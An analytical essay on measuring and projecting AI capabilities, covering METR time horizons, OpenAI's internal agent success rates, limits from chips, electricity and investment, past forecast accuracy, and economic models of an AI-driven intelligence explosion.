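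In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One way to train models on work that no program can check is to have another model grade it, and a model that judges arguments poorly would grade such work poorly. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and said the models' weakness on open-ended work didn't surprise him.

AI agents also struggle with everyday personal tasks. ShellBench, a benchmark that draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents, tests them on such tasks in a setting full of emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of attempts. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical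 runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in about 40% of attempts. In another, they overlooked having to pick up a child from school about 80% of the time.

None of these steps is intellectually hard, but it is difficult to notice which of many details matters. A self-contained test removes most of that difficulty by stating the relevant details in the instructions. Performance also depends on the software around the model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software environment and 38% in another, so changing the software may fix some failures without a better model.

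AI agents' most striking progress on less tidy work has been on the benchmark from Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how often evaluators judge agents' work on real, paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In May 2026 Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%. Six months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

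This is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months on work that people judge as a client would, which is strong evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that can be scored automatically. Still, the best of these agents would disappoint a client more often than not, and the client would have to check every result to find the good ones. Freelance projects also resemble METR's tasks in that the worker usually comes to them as an outsider, so they provide little evidence about jobs that depend on years of familiarity with an organisation.

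### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Citing records of its own research, OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the reported rate rose from 13% to 35%.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system that can finish some tasks of that length may still fail most tasks that take an afternoon.

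The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The figures in the table all come from OpenAI's report, some directly and others through TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

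| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Verifiability alone does not easily explain this order. Agents do worst on serving code, even though a program can test whether it works and how fast it runs. Communication is near the top, and the quality of a message to colleagues is much harder to check. Task length may be part of the reason, since a message usually takes less time to write than serving code. Serving code also has to fit into a large existing system, so familiarity with that system may matter as much as the ability to check the result.

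OpenAI's researchers still regard judgement as a human strength. TechRadar reports that agents struggle with experiment planning and research judgement, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. When researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. Some researchers responsible for the first stage of training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

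### Naam's argument that real-work horizons are minutes long

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses such data to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about AI's current level and its growth. He estimates from OpenAI's success rates by task length that its agents have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on real work. He reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon.

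He estimates benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons. OpenAI's benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as its real-work horizon and Google's is 41 times as long, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates real-work horizons more than a hundredfold.

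A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would only delay the trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued, forecasts of real work based on METR's chart would become less accurate every month.

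Differences in context could explain much of the gap in level. METR's hours measure how long tasks take people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in METR's own test. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know its systems. If so, adjusting for this difference shrinks the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and objects that the gap is much larger. But a tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four, which is not much larger than the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler allowed for in METR's horizons. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from an index, and they are well above the longest 80% horizon he reports from METR itself, which is about four hours.

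This explains the gap, but the gap still matters. An agent working on a company's own code has to cope with that code, and Naam's figure is closer than METR's to what the company would experience.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's conclusion about growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold, as fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two pairs of success rates shows. The fit treats the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

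| Horizon on OpenAI's real work (rough fit) | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest 3.6 months but faster than the seven months METR first reported. The 80% horizon hardly moved because the agents improved most on the longer tasks. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March but cut them by only 37% in October. When success depends less on length, tasks have to be much shorter than the 50% horizon before agents succeed 80% of the time.

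Extrapolating from two points to tasks of a few minutes is unreliable. If the October success rate on the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, so a slightly worse agent would have received a much better score. METR warns of the same effect in its own estimates, which fit a single two-parameter curve to both long and short tasks. Naam used fuller data than these four percentages, so his estimate may be less sensitive. But his finding is compatible with rapid progress on long tasks.

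Ambiguous instructions could also shorten the measured 80% horizon. Suppose that 10% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, because the request makes no sense or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 89% of the possible ones. With the October curve, this alone makes the measured 80% horizon almost three times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would fall short of 80% on tasks of any length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem, and he says the remaining uncertainty changes none of his overall conclusions. How much to correct depends partly on the purpose, though, because a good colleague would ask what an unclear request meant, so some failures on ambiguous tasks are real shortcomings.

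Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae reports OpenAI's own warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise in success. The success rate goes up without any gain in ability when people learn what agents do well and give them more of it, and goes down when people come to trust their agents with harder work. Help Net Security describes researchers assigning more complex and longer tasks during 2026, while high-level planning remained rare. The figures could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents have improved. They probably overstate how capable the agents are, because they exclude work that nobody would think of giving to an agent.

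Success rates also depend on what counts as a failure. In September, OpenAI said that a person still had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take four to eight hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If a single correction from a researcher counts as a failure, an agent can do most of a day's work and still fail. Autonomous success is therefore a poor measure of time saved, though a reasonable measure of whether the agent could replace the researcher. The time saved may also be smaller than it looks because, as METR observes, an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

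Naam has figures for Google from only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. His evidence that it is growing therefore comes from one company's data over a few months, measured at the threshold where those data are hardest to interpret.

### How far the trend generalises

The upward trend extends well beyond automatically scored tasks. Success rates on OpenAI's internal work and on freelance projects have risen quickly, and even results on METR's evaluation-design task have improved over a year. In 2026, AI kept improving outside coding and mathematics as well as within them.

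The task lengths on METR's chart do not carry over directly to real work. By the rough fit above, a 50% horizon of a working week on METR's tasks corresponds to one of about two hours on OpenAI's own work. Many uses also require far more than 50% reliability. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. Length may not be the right scale for some real work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although higher-paid jobs should generally take longer. The METR researcher who mentions this result says he still doesn't know the reason.

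METR has proposed a different measure, the "expenditure horizon", which may suit open-ended work better. According to The Decoder, it compares how much an AI agent and a person must each spend to achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below the horizon, and the person is cheaper above it. Using this measure requires a way to quantify improvement, but not a threshold for success.

The evidence supports the transformative view's premise that capabilities will keep rising, and it does so for a wider range of work than METR's original tasks covered. It gives much less support to forecasts that take the date when AI will replace researchers directly from METR's chart. The evidence is weakest for choosing what to work on and recognising which results matter. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters may not have a reliable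 growth rate for this kind of judgement.

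## Whether the trends can be projected forward

METR's chart shows past growth, but the case for transformative AI depends on that growth continuing. Extending the trend is reasonable if the record is long, the cause of the growth is known and still operating, and no limit is close.

A forecast should depend mostly on how long companies can keep buying more chips, building more data centres and finding better training methods, since these are known to drive the trend. The record is fairly long, at about 16 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to a working week in November 2026. Getting from a working week to a working year would take another 5.6 doublings. Someone who knew nothing else about AI, and thought the present equally likely to fall anywhere in the life of the trend, counted in doublings, would put the chance of at least that many more at 16 / (16 + 5.6), or about 74%.

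### Exponential and S-shaped growth

To see how long an S-curve can pass for exponential growth, let E be the value that exponential growth would reach and K the ceiling. The standard S-curve is

S = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is far below K, the denominator is almost 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. Take an invented horizon that starts at one hour, doubles every four months and has a ceiling of 1,000 hours:

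| Months | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 h | 7.9 h | 1% |
| 24 | 64 h | 60 h | 6% |
| 36 | 512 h | 339 h | 34% |
| 48 | 4,096 h | 804 h | 80% |

After two years, the S-curve is 6% below the exponential. METR could not detect a gap that small, because its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. A year later, the S-curve is so close to its ceiling that it can no longer triple.

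METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That is sensible, but the absence of a slowdown rules out only a nearby ceiling. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a fifth of the ceiling, a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to 4.5, a change that is easy to miss in data this noisy. A 40-hour horizon with no visible slowdown is therefore compatible with a ceiling of 200 hours.

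A trend can also continue after the method that started it stalls. OpenAI has published a measure of its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began improving again with GPT-5.3. On METR's original tasks, the horizon still rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Almost all of that progress must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. If the data are right, one source of growth stalled and another took over in time. That makes the trend look less dependent on any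 single method, though there is no guarantee that the next replacement will also arrive in time.

### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times a 40-hour week, so a horizon of one working week would need about 5.6 doublings to reach a working year. The table shows when different horizons would reach 2,000 hours if each kept growing at the same pace. The rows for OpenAI's own work use the rough fits to its success rates in March and October 2026.

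| Horizon | Level in autumn 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success, recent pace | 40 h | 3.6 months | after 20 months, mid-2028 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success, pace first reported | 40 h | 7 months | after 40 months, early 2030 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success, assuming a fivefold gap | 8 h | 3.6 months | after 29 months, spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's own work, 50% success | 2 h 13 min | 5 months | after 50 months, end of 2030 |
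| OpenAI's own work, 80% success | 16 min | 18 months | after about 20 years |

The last row uses the least reliable fit and shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but it does show how much the projected date depends on the choice of measure. By contrast, an error in the starting level changes the date little when growth is fast. If the true level on METR's tasks were 20 hours instead of 40, the date in the first row would be only 3.6 months later.

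A 2,000-hour horizon would mean that a model completes about half of the self-contained, automatically scored projects that would take a skilled newcomer a year. Someone who already knew the code might need 110 to 400 hours, if the speed advantage METR measured for insiders held for projects that long. Even so, a company that could reliably check the results could run several attempts and keep one that worked, which would transform software development.

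It would not mean that a model could hold down a job for a year, since most of a job is neither self-contained nor automatically scored. Similarly, a commenter on Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argued that a junior developer who has mastered tasks of several weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project. Todd notes that many expect AI to be different. They think a model that can plan and correct its own errors well enough for weeks of work should be able to use the same skills for months of work, so the horizon should grow faster than exponentially.

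The existing data can't settle whether the trends can be projected forward. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly constant relation between human time and difficulty above 30 minutes, but Todd puts the longest task in METR's set at about 30 hours, so most of the range up to 2,000 hours is untested. It may remain untested, because timing even three people on one year-long task would take three working years. Kinniment and colleagues already warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

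### Chips

Computing power is the most expensive input and the easiest to count. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues use the nine-month doubling time in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* to project growth from about 20 million AI chips in 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

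The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, because the newest chips suit that work unusually well. Epoch expects this growth to slow because the next chips should bring a smaller improvement. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch's model, the step from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, while the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2.

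Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice the recent growth rate of chip sales. If the largest run used 5% of the world's AI computing today (an invented figure) and both rates continued, the largest run would need all of it in a little over four years. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch's breakdown of the growth for models trained since 2018. Each year companies used about 1.7 times as many chips per cluster, the chips were 1.4 times as fast, and the runs lasted 1.5 times as long. The increase in run length is the least sustainable of these trends. At that rate, a three-month run would become a one-year run in about three and a half years, and the model would be dated by the time it was finished.

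The supply of chips is also limited. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts a severe shortage of memory. By 2030, he expects the main constraint to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He doesn't expect electricity to hold back growth in the United States.

### Electricity

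Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, puts the power needs of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, about the peak demand of New York State. Growth at the largest sites shows no sign of slowing. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth overall. Asianet Newsable reported that the agency's November 2026 World Energy Outlook projects that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The agency names delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits.

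This projection is hard to reconcile with the number of chips doubling every nine months. Three quarters of the increase averages roughly 43 gigawatts, which would multiply AI's consumption by about two and a half in five years. Heffernan reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved about 1.34-fold a year, or a little over fourfold in five years. The added power and efficiency would together allow about ten times as much computing by 2030, whereas a nine-month doubling, or 2.5-fold growth a year, would bring nearly a hundred times as much. The calculation is crude, since data centres don't draw their full capacity all the time, and efficiency at running agents has lately improved much faster than 1.34-fold a year. But unless the agency's projection is far too low or efficiency gains speed up a lot, the growth in chips has to slow before 2030.

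### Data, algorithms and reinforcement learning

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom began with a great deal of slack, because a large industry already made graphics chips that suited AI and vast amounts of text already existed in digital form. Companies can use up that slack only once. Running short of human writing could matter a lot for work that no program can score, but it should matter less for tasks that a program can score, because a model's own scored attempts supply new training material.

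Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing, and this trend is steep but hard to quantify. Epoch finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Infobae reports that METR, after examining internal data at Anthropic, saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR had no confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

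Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a gain that companies can't repeat. When it uses 1% of the computing for a model, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. This had not happened by November 2026. It could still happen in 2027, but pretraining had already started to improve again at OpenAI, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with the research.

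### Money

Customers have so far paid for a good part of the growth. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The price of renting AI chips, which had been falling about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply.

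Extrapolating revenue can also mislead. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* recounts a calculation by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who extended Anthropic's growth in early 2026 and found that its revenue would equal the world's output in early 2028. OpenAI's growth has already faltered. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier.

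Investment has meanwhile grown faster than income. Epoch estimated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. In August, Epoch concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Chip shares then lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Satariano and colleagues point out that the railway, electrification and dot-com booms all led to downturns before the benefits arrived.

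A fall in share prices makes new data centres harder to finance, but has less effect on those that are nearly complete. Since the largest sites take up to two years to build, a funding shortage in late 2026 might not slow growth in computing capacity much until 2028.

The longer-term limit is the size of the economy. According to Epoch, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Heffernan cites Epoch's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. To add 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, companies would have to increase their spending about 1.7-fold annually, which would bring it to roughly a tenth of US GDP by early 2030. Investors might fund that if AI were by then doing a large share of the economy's work, but almost certainly not otherwise. *METR Time Horizons* similarly concludes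 that AGI may arrive during the rapid build-up of chips, but that if it hasn't arrived by about 2030, further scaling will cost trillions of dollars and progress will probably slow for years.

### How earlier projections turned out

METR's extrapolation was too cautious. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* quotes METR's 2025 paper as predicting that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI would automate many tasks that take people a month within five years. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon on METR's tasks would pass a month of work in mid-2027, almost three years early. Second Thoughts took the study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That interpretation looks wrong in hindsight, at least for benchmark tasks. The article's other objection, that performance on tidy tasks is a poor guide to performance on messy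 ones, has held up better.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, though it was closer than many expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at the pace of a central run of their 2025 model, but at only two thirds of the pace on their published chart, which contained an error. Naam notes that the scenario's chart showed models doing tasks of several months by late 2026.

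The AI Futures Project's later revisions moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had.
- In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
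- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates only slightly earlier. They also acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

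The November change came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They deserve credit for publishing such numbers and changing their minds openly. But their forecasts have moved by years within a few months, most recently because of one heavily redacted report for the most part, so the error bars should be much wider than any single version suggests.

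Predictions of a plateau have been less accurate. Todd notes that the faster trend in Epoch's index began in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Twyman recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI's output as slop in October 2025 and said AGI was a decade away, then said in December that coding agents were dramatically changing his profession. Wiblin judged early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, then publicly retracted that view.

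Marcus has a better defence than most. He says his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling, and he credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification. OpenAI's pretraining measure, which stayed flat from 2023 to late 2025, fits that account. But capabilities still rose during that period, so a sceptic who inferred from the flat measure that AI would stall would have been wrong.

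### How far ahead the trends can be trusted

The size of past errors gives a rough margin for new ones. METR's seven-month pace implied a horizon of about six hours for November 2026, but the actual figure was more than six times higher, an error of almost three doublings over 20 months. If the projection of 2,000 hours in mid-2028 could be off by as much in either direction, the true figure would lie between about 300 and 13,000 hours, or between two months and more than six years of work. One past error is weak evidence for a margin, but a return to the seven-month pace would give about 290 hours, which independently supports the lower end.

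It is reasonable to expect large gains on verifiable software tasks until about mid-2028. Even the low end of that range is seven times the present horizon, and most of the data centres that would supply the computing power are already under construction or planned. An abrupt halt before then would probably require a policy decision, a severe financial crisis or a ceiling on capability that METR's data are too noisy to show. Research judgement can't be forecast in the same way because there is still no reliable estimate of its growth rate.

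The trend alone doesn't support any particular forecast beyond about 2030. Past growth in capabilities depended on growth in chips, electricity and investment, which can't all keep growing at their recent rates. Anyone who expects the doubling to continue has to assume that better algorithms will compensate for the slowdown, most likely because AI is finding them.

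## The argument that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate

Some people expect AI that finds better algorithms to do far more than offset a slowdown in chips and investment. They argue that better AI would be better at AI research and so produce still better AI, with each round of progress coming faster than the last. This is called an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

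The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good concluded that such a machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

An intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow from machines designing better machines, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, that successor designs one 5% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would continue forever, but no machine would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

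In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after. Chalmers means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows for "defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. Premise 3 asserts the intelligence explosion, and he supports it with the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument depends mostly on this thesis. If it holds, a machine that is 10% better can build one that is at least another 10% better, and the gains never shrink. The thesis doesn't cover how long each step takes. At 10% a step, a thousandfold gain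 takes 73 generations, or about 18 years if each generation takes three months.

As one piece of historical evidence, Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing's ability to design machines differed only a little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability. Both replies are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support.

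The thesis also lacks a definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess ratings, which measure a player's strength on a logarithmic scale. A program that gains 200 rating points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, roughly tripling each year.

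### The growth model

Recent work avoids this problem by measuring how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so there are then two AI researchers.

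If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. The one after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers write in a little over a month. Progress accelerates even though each doubling is harder than the last. But if the number of papers triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

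Economists use a general version of this model for technological progress:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

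If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort E grows in proportion to software efficiency A. The growth rate of A is then a constant times A^(λ−β), which increases with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

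Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, that is 0.87 times as long if λ = 1.2 and 1.23 times as long if λ = 0.7. In the table, the first doubling takes four months in both of these cases and in the one between them.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 months | 4 months | 9.2 months |
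| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 4 months | 26 months |
| Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 23 months | 40 months | 10 years |

So a fairly small difference in r separates a thousandfold gain in two years from the same gain in ten.

The model replaces Chalmers's doubtful premise with a much safer one, since doubling the efficiency of software lets a company run twice as many copies. But running more copies doesn't make each one more intelligent, and Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Ord still treats the model as a kind of lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more than improving efficiency.

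### Why the curve would not reach infinity

Taken literally, the model with r = 1.2 reaches infinite efficiency after 31 months. Hardly anyone expects that, and Ord gives one reason it wouldn't happen. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, and they give a finite result however large the gain from each round.

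A training run can currently take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Some changes, such as improving the software around a model, don't need a long training run.

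Ord doubts that such changes alone could sustain an explosion. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over research from people, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

He also warns that some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean only that a model did such tasks with perfect reliability.

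### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates that Epoch AI had made for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
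| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, later measured effort by the number of published papers and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

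Chan and colleagues averaged these figures across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

This calculation probably overstates the acceleration. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two years. But the calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, if AI of that quality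 needed no more computing power than today's models.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the effort behind them. They therefore tried a second method, using data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If computing counts for two thirds of research input, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out research done elsewhere. Including academia, where effort has probably grown more slowly, would raise the estimate.

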